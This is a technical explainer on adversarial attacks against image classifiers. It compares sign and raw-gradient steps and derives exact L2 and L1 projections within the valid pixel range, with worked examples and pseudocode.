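Suppose the limit on a coordinate is 1 and the raw steps so far add up to 2.5. The simpler attack has clipped the coordinate to 1, so a next step of −0.5 moves it to 0.5, although nearly all the evidence so far favoured a large positive change. RGD keeps the unclipped total, which preserves the strength of the earlier gradients. That total falls only to 2.0, so the coordinate in the image stays at 1.

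On the CIFAR-10 model mentioned above, the three attacks produced these results:

| Attack | Robust accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Coordinates at the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.5% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped | 58.7% | 46.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.7% | 45.1% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

The first column does not contradict the theory, because the first sign step was not the full-radius step from the original picture that the linear approximation recommends. Only 31.7% of the coordinates had reached the limit after that step. The sign attack also started from a random point, while the other two started from x. Swapping the starting points changed each attack's seven-step result by less than 0.2 points.

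By the seventh step, RGD was the strongest attack, even though it had fewer coordinates at the limit than the sign attack. Reaching the corners evidently helps, since the clipped raw attack had the fewest coordinates at the limit and did worst, but the choice of corner and coordinates also matters.

Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step comparison in 19 combinations of model and radius on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The sign beat the clipped raw gradient in 15 of them, by up to 4.9 points. RGD tied with the sign in two and beat it in the other 17, but by at most 1.15 points. RGD's lead usually grew with the radius, and at 4/255 the three attacks performed about equally on the model in the table.

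RGD's lead also shrinks as the number of steps grows. Yang and colleagues used RGD for the first two steps of AutoAttack's 100-step cross-entropy attack, which adjusts its own step size. This lowered robust accuracy by between 0 and 0.33 points over 11 models. The choice between the sign and this version of the raw gradient therefore hardly matters for an evaluation with a hundred or more iterations. It could matter for training, where each attack gets only a few steps. Models that Yang and colleagues trained on RGD examples had 1.7 to 16.8 points more robust accuracy than models trained on sign-attack examples. I would not rely on the top of that range, because the baselines were weak. One network trained with five sign steps reached only 29.3%, while Mądry and colleagues got above 43% from their smaller CIFAR-10 network with seven.

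### The dispute over transfer

Much of the criticism of sign steps concerns transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes an adversarial example on one model and uses it on another. The steepest step for the first model may not be the best step for the second, so the first-order argument no longer justifies using the sign.

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* reports that its replacement for the sign beat the best existing transfer attacks by 11.3% on average and 27.5% at most on normally trained models, and by 7.0% on average on models with defences. Yang and colleagues found something similar for RGD. They used ten-step attacks at radius 8/255 to generate images on one CIFAR-10 network, then tested the images on another, DenseNet-121. The sign attack succeeded on 65.7% of them, the clipped raw attack on 43.1% and RGD on 79.7%. Against adversarially trained targets at the same radius, the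 three success rates were within about 1.5 percentage points of one another.

Another approach compresses the gradient's magnitudes without removing them. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2022) agrees that the sign helps produce enough perturbation, but replaces it with a logarithmic rescaling. The 2023 version of the paper gives the example gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸). The sign turns it into (1, 1), and the rescaling into (1.46, 0.54), which is about 20 degrees from the gradient instead of 45. When scaled to the same largest change, the two steps are equally good to first order, because moving the second coordinate gains practically nothing. The difference could still matter on another model, where that coordinate may have a larger slope of either sign. With entries this small, a tiny error in the gradient can also change the rescaled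 step considerably, and the method samples additional gradients partly to reduce that uncertainty.

The dispute is still open. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, gives the critique of the sign its own section. Yet Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, say that the leading transfer attacks construct the direction differently but finish each iteration with the same sign step and L-infinity projection. They object that so many coordinates end up near +ε or −ε that the images show visible colour speckle. They add a penalty on the largest coordinate change, and at radius 16/255 this improved two measures of image quality by 17% and 14% on average while success rates held steady or rose. This suggests that a transfer attack doesn't need all of the movement to corners.

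### Normalising the L2 step

The L2 step discards only the gradient's length, so there is no similar dispute about lost magnitudes. Mądry and colleagues normalised their L2 steps to a fixed length to make the step size easier to tune.

If the gradient g is not divided by its L2 norm, the step length is η‖g‖₂, so the tiny gradients of a confident classifier stall the attack. For example, with radius ε = 0.5 and η = 2.5ε/100 = 0.0125, a gradient of norm 0.0001 gives a step of length 0.00000125. As long as the gradient stays about this small, a hundred steps cover at most 1/4000 of the radius. The image hardly changes, so its predicted class stays the same and the evaluator counts it as robust.

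Multiplying η by 10,000 would fix the attack on this image but break it on others. For an image where ‖g‖₂ is 1, each step would have length 125, or 250 times the radius. The projection would then move the image to a new point on the boundary at every iteration, determined almost entirely by the latest gradient, so the attack could never make a small adjustment. Gradient lengths differ between images and change during an attack, so no single multiplier works for all of them. The omission is easy to make, and it has occurred in released attack software.

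The program must compute ‖g‖₂ separately for each image, because dividing a batch by its joint norm gives short steps to images with small gradients. Programmers often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but if that constant is 10⁻¹⁰ and ‖g‖₂ is 10⁻¹³, the step has only about a thousandth of its intended length. Testing separately for a zero gradient avoids this shortening, although normalisation cannot recover a direction from a gradient that has rounded to exactly zero.

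### The exact L2 projection

The L2 limit links the coordinates, since a large change to one leaves less for the rest. Projecting onto the ball alone only requires multiplying a perturbation longer than ε by ε divided by its length, and projecting onto the box alone only requires clipping. Doing one after the other does not in general give the nearest point in the intersection of the ball and the box.

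To derive the exact projection, write a = u − x for the perturbation after the step. The task is to find the δ that minimises

(δ₁ − a₁)² + … + (δ_d − a_d)²

subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i. If clipping u to the box already gives a perturbation of length at most ε, that is the answer, because no point of the box is nearer to u. Otherwise, add a penalty λ(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) with λ > 0 and ignore the L2 limit for the moment. The problem now separates into one parabola per coordinate,

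(δ_i − a_i)² + λδ_i²,

with its lowest point at a_i/(1 + λ). If that value is outside the allowed interval, the best choice is the nearer end of the interval. With s = 1/(1 + λ), the solution is

z = clip(x + s(u − x), 0, 1).

The last step is to choose s so that the perturbation, now called δ*, has length exactly ε. Then δ* solves the original problem. Any other valid perturbation δ has a penalised total at least as large as that of δ*. The penalty part for δ is no larger, because δ has length at most ε, so its squared distance must be at least as large. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) gives this solution in terms of λ and finds λ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half that contains the answer.

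The search works because the length of clip(x + s·a, 0, 1) − x never falls as s grows. At s = ε/‖a‖₂, plain rescaling gives length ε and clipping can only shorten it, so this s is either correct or too small. At s = 1 the length is above ε, since otherwise there would have been nothing to search for. The complete L2 attack is:

```
z = x, or a random point in the valid set
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of the loss at z
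    if g is zero: stop, or restart elsewhere
    z = project(z + alpha * g / norm(g))
return z

project(u):
    a = u - x
    w = clip(u, 0, 1)
    if norm(w - x) <= eps: return w
    low  = eps / norm(a)
    high = 1
    repeat 30 times:
        s = (low + high) / 2
        if norm(clip(x + s*a, 0, 1) - x) > eps: high = s
        else: low = s
    return clip(x + low*a, 0, 1)
```

Thirty halvings determine s to within about one part in a billion, and returning the lower end of the final interval keeps the result inside the ball up to rounding error. Each halving takes a few operations per coordinate, which is negligible compared with a pass through the network.

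*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives a method for computing s without bisection. Let c_i be the distance coordinate i can move in the direction of a_i before it is clipped. The squared length after clipping is then the sum of min(s²a_i², c_i²) over all coordinates. This sum is piecewise linear in s², with a bend wherever a coordinate reaches its limit c_i. Sorting the bends shows which segment reaches ε², and solving a linear equation on that segment gives s.

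Their function, however, scales a perturbation so that its length after clipping is exactly ε, even if this means enlarging it. A projection must leave a valid point unchanged, so code that uses the function as a projection needs the initial check in the pseudocode above.

### A worked example

Let x = (0.9, 0.5), u − x = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.5. Within the box [0, 1]², the first coordinate can rise by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.5, so clipping u to the box gives the perturbation (0.1, 0.5). Its length is about 0.51, which still exceeds the L2 limit ε.

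The first coordinate reaches its bound at s = 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.167 and the second at s = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Between those values, the squared length is 0.1² + (0.8s)². Setting this equal to 0.25 gives s ≈ 0.612, which is inside the range, so the second coordinate changes by 0.8 × 0.612 ≈ 0.49. The table compares the exact answer with the two shortcuts.

| Method | Perturbation | Length | Distance from u |
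|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale to the ball, then clip | (0.100, 0.400) | 0.412 | 0.640 |
| Clip to the box, then rescale | (0.098, 0.490) | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| Exact projection | (0.100, 0.490) | 0.500 | 0.588 |

Rescaling first reduces the perturbation to (0.3, 0.4), and clipping then removes 0.2 from the first coordinate. Neither step increases the second coordinate to compensate, so the result uses only 82% of the radius. Clipping first removes the out-of-range part of the change before rescaling, so the result has the full length. The only drawback is that the first coordinate ends slightly short of its limit.

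*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* proves that both shortcuts always return a valid picture, because clipping to a box that contains x never lengthens a perturbation and shrinking a perturbation never takes a picture out of the box. It also reports, without giving numbers, that clipping before shrinking approximates the exact projection much better in practice.

That preference depends on the step being reasonably short. With x = (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, an unnormalised gradient can produce a perturbation as large as (5, 1). Clipping first reduces it to (0.5, 0.5), and rescaling then gives (0.21, 0.21), which loses the fivefold difference between the coordinates. Rescaling first gives (0.294, 0.059), which is the exact projection because both coordinates of the perturbed input stay within the valid range.

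### How much the order matters at usual radii

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much robust accuracy depends on the L2 projection. Croce and Hein compared exact and approximate projections for L1. For L2, the effect is probably small when an attack takes many short steps.

The 18% loss in the worked example comes from a perturbation twice as long as the radius. The loss is much smaller if the attack takes steps of 0.0125 on the same picture, with a constant gradient in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and still rescales before clipping. Once the first coordinate reaches its limit, each new step pushes it only 0.0075 past that limit, so clipping removes very little, and later steps enlarge the second coordinate. The perturbation settles at about (0.1, 0.489), with a length of 0.499, which is 0.2% short of the radius. With steps of 0.05, the shortfall is about 0.9%.

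The shortfall is larger when an attack takes one long step, with no later steps to correct it. Suppose a quarter of the squared length of a full-radius step falls on coordinates that are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move in the required direction. Rescaling and then clipping leaves a perturbation whose length is √0.75 ≈ 87% of the radius. Images with large black or white areas are the most likely to lose this much. Rauber and Bethge considered such a case, in which an attack adds random noise of a chosen length and clips it once. Earlier code for these noise attacks searched for the right scale approximately, but their method computes it exactly.

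## Projecting onto the L1 ball within the valid pixel range

The exact L2 projection multiplies every coordinate's change by one factor, while the exact L1 projection subtracts one amount from the size of every change. The program has to find that factor or amount, and both projections then clip. The usual L1 shortcut subtracts the wrong amount whenever clipping changes the result, and it can leave half of the radius unused.

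### Thresholding onto the ball alone

Leave out the pixel range for now, and let a = u − x be the perturbation after the step. If its L1 norm is at most ε, u is already in the ball. Otherwise the task is to find the δ that minimises

½[(δ₁ − a₁)² + … + (δ_d − a_d)²] subject to |δ₁| + … + |δ_d| ≤ ε.

The best δ never changes a coordinate in the opposite direction to a, because setting that change to zero would shorten the perturbation and bring it nearer to a. Only the sizes w_i = |δ_i| remain to be found. As with L2, replace the limit by a penalty, here λ(w₁ + … + w_d). Each coordinate then has its own problem, to minimise ½(|a_i| − w_i)² + λw_i over w_i ≥ 0. The slope of this expression is w_i − |a_i| + λ, so the minimum is at |a_i| − λ, or at 0 if that is negative:

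w_i = max(0, |a_i| − λ).

This operation is called soft thresholding. It reduces the magnitude of every coordinate that stays nonzero by the same amount, because the projection minimizes the squared distance to a. If one coordinate lost 0.3 and another lost 0.1, shifting a little of the reduction from the first to the second would bring the result closer to a. A coordinate can lose less than the others only if it reaches zero.

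The right λ makes the sizes add up to ε. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, find it by sorting the sizes |a_i| from largest to smallest, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_d. If exactly the ρ largest survive, then

λ = (μ₁ + … + μ_ρ − ε)/ρ.

We can find ρ by lowering a trial threshold from the largest size, μ₁. When the threshold reaches μ_j, the sizes above it exceed it by a total of (μ₁ − μ_j) + (μ₂ − μ_j) + … + (μ_(j−1) − μ_j). If this total is below ε, the threshold must go lower, so coordinate j stays nonzero. ρ is the largest j for which this holds.

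Suppose three coordinates have sizes 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the radius is 0.5. Subtracting 0.6 from each size and setting negative results to 0 leaves a total of 0. Subtracting 0.4 instead leaves 0.2, and subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.8. Only the first two totals are below the radius, so two coordinates stay nonzero. The threshold is (0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, and the projected sizes are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.

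Duchi and colleagues trace the sorting method to work by Gafni and Bertsekas in 1984 and list several later rediscoveries. They also give a version that avoids sorting and takes time proportional to d on average. Condat (2016), in *Fast projection onto the simplex and the l1 ball*, presents a faster exact algorithm and corrects an error in Duchi and colleagues' paper. *A filtered bucket-clustering method for projection onto the simplex* gives an algorithm that takes time proportional to d even in the worst case. These gains matter for problems with millions of coordinates, but an attack on a CIFAR-10 picture sorts only 3,072 numbers per iteration, which takes little time compared with a forward and backward pass through a network.

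Unlike the L2 projection, thresholding can undo earlier changes completely. Suppose a perturbation spread over 100 coordinates has an L1 norm of 12, equal to the radius, and a step then adds 3.06 to the norm, spread equally over 31 new coordinates. The projection removes 3.06 in total from the 131 coordinates, or about 0.023 from each. Each new coordinate's change shrinks from 0.099 to about 0.075. Any coordinate whose older change was smaller than the threshold returns to its original value.

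### Adding the pixel range

γ_i denotes the distance from the original value x_i of coordinate i to the limit of the valid pixel range in its direction of travel. It is 1 − x_i if a_i is positive and x_i if a_i is negative. Because this distance is measured from the original image, it does not shrink as the attack proceeds.

The argument about direction still holds. A change of zero is always within the pixel range, so cancelling a change in the wrong direction never produces an invalid picture. The task is therefore to find sizes w_i that minimise

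½[(|a₁| − w₁)² + … + (|a_d| − w_d)²]

subject to w₁ + … + w_d ≤ ε and 0 ≤ w_i ≤ γ_i for every i.

Croce and Hein solve this with the standard optimality conditions. Each limit gets a multiplier: λ for the radius, κ_i for the upper limit w_i ≤ γ_i and β_i for the lower limit w_i ≥ 0. No multiplier may be negative, and a multiplier must be zero unless its limit holds with equality. The problem is convex with linear limits, so a valid set of sizes is optimal exactly when such multipliers exist and satisfy

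w_i − |a_i| + λ + κ_i − β_i = 0 for every i.

A coordinate without any room has w_i = 0. Every other coordinate falls under one of three cases:

- If w_i is strictly between 0 and γ_i, then κ_i and β_i are both zero, so w_i = |a_i| − λ.
- If w_i = 0, then κ_i is zero and β_i = λ − |a_i|. This cannot be negative, so |a_i| is at most λ.
- If w_i = γ_i, then β_i is zero and κ_i = |a_i| − λ − γ_i. This cannot be negative, so |a_i| − λ is at least γ_i.

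One formula covers all of them:

w_i = max(0, min(|a_i| − λ, γ_i)).

If clipping u to the pixel range gives an L1 norm of at most ε, then λ = 0 and the clipped image is the projection. Otherwise, λ must make the norm exactly ε.

The exact projection and project-then-clip both apply a threshold and then a clip, and they differ only in λ. The exact projection chooses λ so that the norm is ε after clipping, whereas project-then-clip chooses it so that the norm is ε before clipping. Maini and colleagues take their L1 projection from Duchi and colleagues, whose method covers only the ball. According to Croce and Hein, the attacks of Maini and colleagues and of Tramèr and Boneh both project onto the ball and then clip. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* calls this a "lazy" projection.

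The exact solution is older than its use in L1 attacks. Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao derived the same rule in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (2010) for problems such as dividing a food supply among states with different levels of demand. They noted that Megiddo and Tamir had solved a more general class of problems in 1993. Wang, Zhang and colleagues published the solution for adversarial attacks in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (2019), two years before Croce and Hein. That paper is an earlier version of the one that supplied the exact L2 solution.

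Wang and colleagues propose finding λ by bisection and supply a starting interval. Croce and Hein credit them with the form of the solution but write, not quite correctly, that they gave no algorithm for computing it. Wang and colleagues' formula misprints the sign of a negative number as 0 instead of −1, so code that copied it literally would cancel every darkening change whenever it had to apply the threshold.

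### Computing the threshold

Let T(λ) be the sum of the sizes w_i for a given λ. As λ rises from zero, a coordinate with |a_i| > γ_i stays at its limit γ_i until λ reaches |a_i| − γ_i. It then shrinks at the same rate as λ grows, and reaches zero at λ = |a_i|. A coordinate that starts within its limit shrinks from the beginning. T is therefore piecewise linear, with at most two bends per coordinate, and its slope is −M, where M is the number of coordinates currently shrinking.

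Croce and Hein's method sorts the bends and walks through them until T would fall to ε:

```
a = u - x
gamma_i = 1 - x_i if a_i > 0, otherwise x_i
total = sum of min(|a_i|, gamma_i)
if total <= eps: return clip(u, 0, 1)

M   = number of i with 0 < |a_i| <= gamma_i
lam = 0
bends = for every i: (|a_i| - gamma_i, +1) and (|a_i|, -1)
keep the bends at positive positions, sorted from low to high

for each (t, change) in bends:
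    next_total = total - M * (t - lam)
    if next_total <= eps:
        lam = lam + (total - eps) / M
        stop the loop
    total = next_total
    lam   = t
    M     = M + change

return x + sign(a) * max(0, min(|a| - lam, gamma))
```

Sorting the bends, of which there are at most 2d, takes O(d log d) time, the same order as the sort needed to project onto the L1 ball alone. Going through the sorted bends then takes a fixed number of operations per bend.

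The printed listing in Croce and Hein's paper has errors, so it is safer to implement the projection from the text of the proof. The listing sorts the bends from high to low instead of low to high, and it raises M where a coordinate reaches zero instead of lowering it. For x = (0.5, 0.5), a = (0.4, 0.1) and ε = 0.2, the exact projection changes the coordinates by 0.2 and 0. The listing stops after the first bend with λ = 0.15 and returns changes of 0.25 and 0, whose sum exceeds the radius.

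Das Gupta and colleagues' algorithm avoids the full sort. It computes T at the median of the remaining bends, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and keeps running sums for the discarded coordinates. Each round handles about half as many bends as the previous one, so the total work is proportional to d. In 2010 the algorithm took about 0.22 seconds for a vector with a million nonzero entries.

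Bisection, as in the L2 projection, needs less code than either method, and it works here because T never increases as λ grows. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, start from the interval between 0 and the largest |a_i| and halve it 32 times. Wang and colleagues lower the upper end by ε/d, which is safe because every size is then at most ε/d, so the sizes add up to at most ε. The picture given by the upper end of the final interval is inside the ball, apart from rounding error. For a CIFAR-10 picture with no |a_i| above 13, the unused part of the radius after 32 halvings is less than 0.00001.

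More than one λ can be correct. If every changed coordinate is at its limit and the limits add up to exactly ε, raising λ slightly does not change the projected image. That image is unique, so the program can use any correct λ.

### A worked example

Let x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), a = (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and ε = 0.5. All three coordinates are rising, so the room is γ = (0.1, 0.5, 0.8).

Project-then-clip first projects onto the L1 ball without accounting for the valid pixel range. The sizes are the same as in the earlier example, so the threshold is 0.25 and the projection is (0.35, 0.15, 0). This would put the first coordinate at 1.25, so clipping it to 1 reduces its change from 0.35 to 0.1. The result, (0.1, 0.15, 0), has an L1 norm of 0.25, which is half the radius.

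For the exact projection, clipping alone would give sizes of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, with a total of 0.6. The second and third coordinates are within their limits, so M = 2. The bends, in increasing order, are:

| λ | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The third coordinate reaches zero |
| 0.4 | The second coordinate reaches zero |
| 0.5 | The first coordinate starts to shrink |
| 0.6 | The first coordinate reaches zero |

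Raising λ to the first bend would lower the total by 0.2, to 0.4, which is too low. So λ = (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.05, and the perturbation is (0.1, 0.35, 0.05). The threshold doesn't reduce the first coordinate, because 0.6 − 0.05 is still above its limit of 0.1.

A programmer might instead reverse the order of the shortcut, first clipping to (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and then thresholding onto the ball. All three coordinates stay nonzero, so each shrinks by 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033.

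| Method | Perturbation | L1 norm | Euclidean distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold onto the ball, then clip | (0.100, 0.150, 0) | 0.25 | 0.568 |
| Clip to the box, then threshold | (0.067, 0.367, 0.067) | 0.50 | 0.535 |
| Exact projection | (0.100, 0.350, 0.050) | 0.50 | 0.505 |

Clipping first always uses as much of the radius as the exact projection does, because if the clipped perturbation is too long, thresholding brings its norm to exactly ε. The shortcut's fault is how it divides the radius among the coordinates. Clipping discards the information that the first coordinate was meant to change by 0.6, so the program treats a strongly pushed coordinate and a weakly pushed one alike.

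The differences also affect the attack's progress. If the loss is linear with slopes of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in the three coordinates, project-then-clip raises it by 0.12, clipping first by 0.193 and the exact projection by 0.205. The largest possible gain in the valid set is 0.22, at (0.1, 0.4, 0). The exact projection does not reach that point in one step because it returns the valid point nearest to u rather than the one with the highest loss.

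### Why project-then-clip never uses more of the radius

Croce and Hein prove that project-then-clip always returns a valid image that is never farther from x in L1 norm than the exact projection is. Both facts follow from the formulas above.

As under L2, the result is valid because clipping to a box that contains x never increases the perturbation's norm. A norm of at most ε therefore stays at most ε.

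If the norm of a is at most ε, projecting onto the ball changes nothing, and both methods only clip u.

Now suppose the norm of a is above ε, and let λ_B be the threshold for the ball alone. Project-then-clip gives the sizes max(0, min(|a_i| − λ_B, γ_i)). Their sum is T(λ_B), which is at most ε because the unclipped sizes add up to ε. The exact projection uses either λ = 0 or a λ with T(λ) = ε. Since T never rises as λ grows, λ can be chosen no larger than λ_B in both cases. A smaller threshold cannot reduce any of the sizes, so the exact projection changes every coordinate by at least as much as project-then-clip does, which is a stronger result than the comparison of norms.

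The exact projection can differ from the result of projecting onto the ball and then clipping only if the norm of a is above ε and the projection onto the ball lies outside the box. Clipping then reduces the norm, so T(λ_B) is strictly below ε. If the exact projection has norm ε, it is strictly farther from x than the clipped point.

If the exact projection has a norm below ε, it is u clipped to the pixel range. It is still strictly farther from x than the project-then-clip result if at least one coordinate of u moved and stayed within the range, because project-then-clip shortens that coordinate's change unnecessarily. The same holds if a coordinate that had room to move goes past its limit by less than λ_B. The two results are equal only if every coordinate that moved and had room goes past its limit by at least λ_B, since both methods then leave these coordinates at their limits.

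The exact projection therefore cannot always use the whole radius. Suppose an attack starts at x and puts a step of length 12 on a single coordinate. The norm of a is 12, so both methods only clip, and the coordinate changes by at most 1. To use the whole radius, the step must change enough coordinates that their combined room is at least 12, because the projection cannot add any.

In project-then-clip, clipping removes at most the length of the step. The picture was valid before the step, and thresholding only reduces changes, so a coordinate can overshoot its limit by no more than the step moved it. With a radius of 12 and a step of 3.06, at least 8.94 of the radius, or about 74%, stays in use whenever the norm of a exceeds 12. If the step is as long as the radius, there is no such guarantee.

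### Sparse steps leave more of the radius unused

Croce and Hein simulated how much the two methods differ for steps of varying sparsity. They drew the original picture x uniformly from the box and obtained the starting point by projecting a normally distributed random vector onto the valid set. They then took a top-k step, which changes k coordinates by equal amounts, with a total length equal to the radius. They projected the result with each method and measured the L1 distance of each projection from x. They repeated this 100 times for each value of k.

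The exact projection stayed on the surface of the L1 ball. Projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the pixel range gave points well inside it when the step changed few coordinates, and Croce and Hein describe this method's behaviour as quite poor below about 50 changed coordinates. The gap between the two methods narrowed as the step changed more coordinates.

Sparsity matters because clipping to the valid pixel range tends to remove more from a perturbation concentrated in fewer coordinates. Suppose the projection onto the L1 ball returns a perturbation of L1 length 12 spread equally over k coordinates, and the distance each coordinate can move before leaving the valid range is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A coordinate that changes by t ≤ 1 loses t²/2 on average to clipping. Each coordinate changes by 12/k, so the average total loss is k(12/k)²/2 = 72/k for k ≥ 12.

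| Coordinates changed | Change in each | Average L1 norm after clipping | Share of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 31 | 0.39 | 9.7 | 81% |
| 50 | 0.24 | 10.6 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 11.3 | 94% |
| 614 | 0.02 | 11.9 | 99% |

These figures differ from the simulation's results because the simulated perturbations also contained changes from the starting point. Those earlier changes help the exact projection stay on the surface. When a newly changed coordinate hits its limit, the exact projection lowers the threshold, so the other coordinates keep more of their changes.

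The simulation probably overstates the problem for attacks with shorter steps. Croce and Hein argue that the bias towards the interior keeps SLIDE in particular, Tramèr and Boneh's L1 attack, from exploring large parts of the valid set. But they ran SLIDE with a step size of 3.06, about a quarter of the step in the simulation. SLIDE changes 31 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image per step, so each one moves by about 0.1 and fewer of them overshoot.

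Project-then-clip leaves a valid picture unchanged, so some step can reach every point of the valid set, and "hides" is also too strong if taken literally. But steps with large overshoots keep landing in the interior, and the attack must use later iterations to get back to the surface. This weakens the attacks, since the exact projection improved them in almost all of Croce and Hein's comparisons.

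### Limiting each coordinate as well

The same projection can also cap the change to any one coordinate at c by replacing γ_i with the smaller of γ_i and c. Shirian and colleagues use this to test how much L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few coordinates.

To test clipping after the fact, they attacked 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with an L1 radius of 4 and a cap of 16/255. One version of the attack applied the exact projection throughout. The other ran without the cap, and they clipped the finished perturbation to the cap.

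| Attack | Success with exact projection during the attack | Success with clipping at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein's L1 attack | 92.2% | 46.7% |
| FMN, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation | 91.9% | 3.8% |

Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation, and the attack cannot then use the freed radius elsewhere. The effect is largest for FMN, presumably because its perturbations are barely large enough to succeed before clipping. The figures do not show how much project-then-clip weakens an ordinary L1 attack. Project-then-clip acts at every iteration, so later steps can recover some of the loss, and the pixel range usually allows much larger changes to each pixel than 16/255.

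With the exact projection, a cap reduces attack success only slightly on ordinary, non-robust classifiers. Shirian and colleagues tried 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, and for each chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. All the chosen caps were 32/255 or lower. At those caps the median attack kept 97% of its success, while the largest change to any coordinate fell by about 80%. The six results for SLIDE need some caution, because the uncapped runs used its original projection and the capped runs used the exact one, so some of its retained success may come from the better projection.

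In a few cases the cap even made the attack stronger. Against the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16, at an L1 radius of 20, Croce and Hein's attack succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed some allowed adversarial examples. More searching reduces such gaps. On 700 pictures for another ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 raised success by 4 points after one run but by only 2 points after five. Croce and Hein's attack uses the exact projection when there is no cap, so an inexact projection cannot explain these misses.

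## Why the one-coordinate L1 step works poorly

Even with the exact projection, an L1 attack can use only the coordinates that its steps have changed. The textbook attack takes the one-coordinate step, so each gradient adds at most one coordinate to the perturbation. At a radius of 12, it needs dozens of iterations to build a perturbation of the allowed size. It can waste many of those iterations on coordinates that cannot move, or on shifting weight back and forth between equally good coordinates.

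### One coordinate per gradient

Coordinate descent methods change one coordinate at a time. They make sense when computing one slope takes much less work than computing all the slopes, but in a neural network the work is about the same. *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes existing L1 attacks in general as coordinate descent on K coordinates at a time; the textbook step is the case K = 1.

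In a mid-grey picture, each coordinate can move by at most 0.5, so a perturbation of L1 norm 12 must change at least 24 coordinates. The table shows the fewest iterations the one-coordinate attack with exact projection needs to use the whole radius.

| Step length | Iterations per coordinate | Iterations to use the radius | Share of each step lost to clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 240 | none |
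| 0.5 | 1 | 24 | none |
| 3.06 | 1 | 24 | 84% |

Clipping here removes any part of a step beyond 0.5, so an attack limited to 10 iterations can use at most 5 of the L1 budget of 12, whatever its step length.

### Steps that the box cancels

These counts apply only if every step goes to a coordinate that can still move, which the one-coordinate rule does not ensure. If the network is close to linear around the picture, the coordinate with the largest slope keeps the largest slope after it reaches 0 or 1. As in the earlier two-coordinate example, the attack then repeats the same step until its iterations run out, and the exact projection cancels that step each time.

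With project-then-clip, a step can even shrink the perturbation. Suppose 24 coordinates have each changed by 0.5, which uses the whole radius of 12, and one of them is at its limit while the other 23 can still grow. A step of 3.06 on the blocked coordinate raises the norm to 15.06. Thresholding onto the ball then takes 0.1275 from every coordinate. Clipping returns the blocked one to 0.5, so the only effect is to shrink the other 23 to about 0.37 and the norm to 9.07. If the rule keeps choosing the same coordinate, the norm settles at 8.94.

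Tramèr and Boneh avoid this in SLIDE by ignoring blocked coordinates. With this rule, a one-coordinate attack pushes one coordinate to its limit, moves on to the one with the next largest slope, and continues until the perturbation reaches the L1 radius.

On a nearly linear loss, however, the first gradient already determines this sequence. Croce and Hein derive the best perturbation for a linear loss under both the radius and the box limits. It moves coordinates to their limits, in order of slope size, until it reaches the radius. For a picture drawn at random from the box, they find that it changes slightly more than 2ε coordinates on average, or about 25 at radius 12. The one-coordinate attack would compute about 25 gradients to build a perturbation that one gradient determines. Croce and Hein think that even steps on about 2ε coordinates make slow progress under the usual iteration budgets.

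### Oscillation at the radius

Once the perturbation's L1 norm equals the radius, increasing the size of one coordinate requires shrinking others. Suppose the radius is 1, the perturbation is (0.5, 0.5), the gradient is (1, 1), and the box is too far away to affect the step. No other point in the ball gives a higher value of the linear approximation, so the attack should stay where it is. Ordinary gradient ascent stays there because it adds the same amount to both coordinates and the projection then subtracts that amount from each.

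The one-coordinate step changes only one of the coordinates. If it adds 0.2 to the first, the picture moves to (0.7, 0.5), and the projection subtracts 0.1 from each change to give (0.6, 0.4). The predicted loss is the same as before. If the real loss curves downward slightly, the first coordinate now has the smaller slope, so the next step adds 0.2 to the second and gives (0.6, 0.6), which projects back to (0.5, 0.5). The attack can repeat this cycle for the rest of the run.

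When the step length α is small, each coordinate swings by α/2, and the loss falls short of its peak by an amount proportional to α². A step of length 2 takes the perturbation from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) and then to (0, 1), so each step erases the previous one. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation, but they slow the early part of the attack, when it still has to fill two dozen coordinates.

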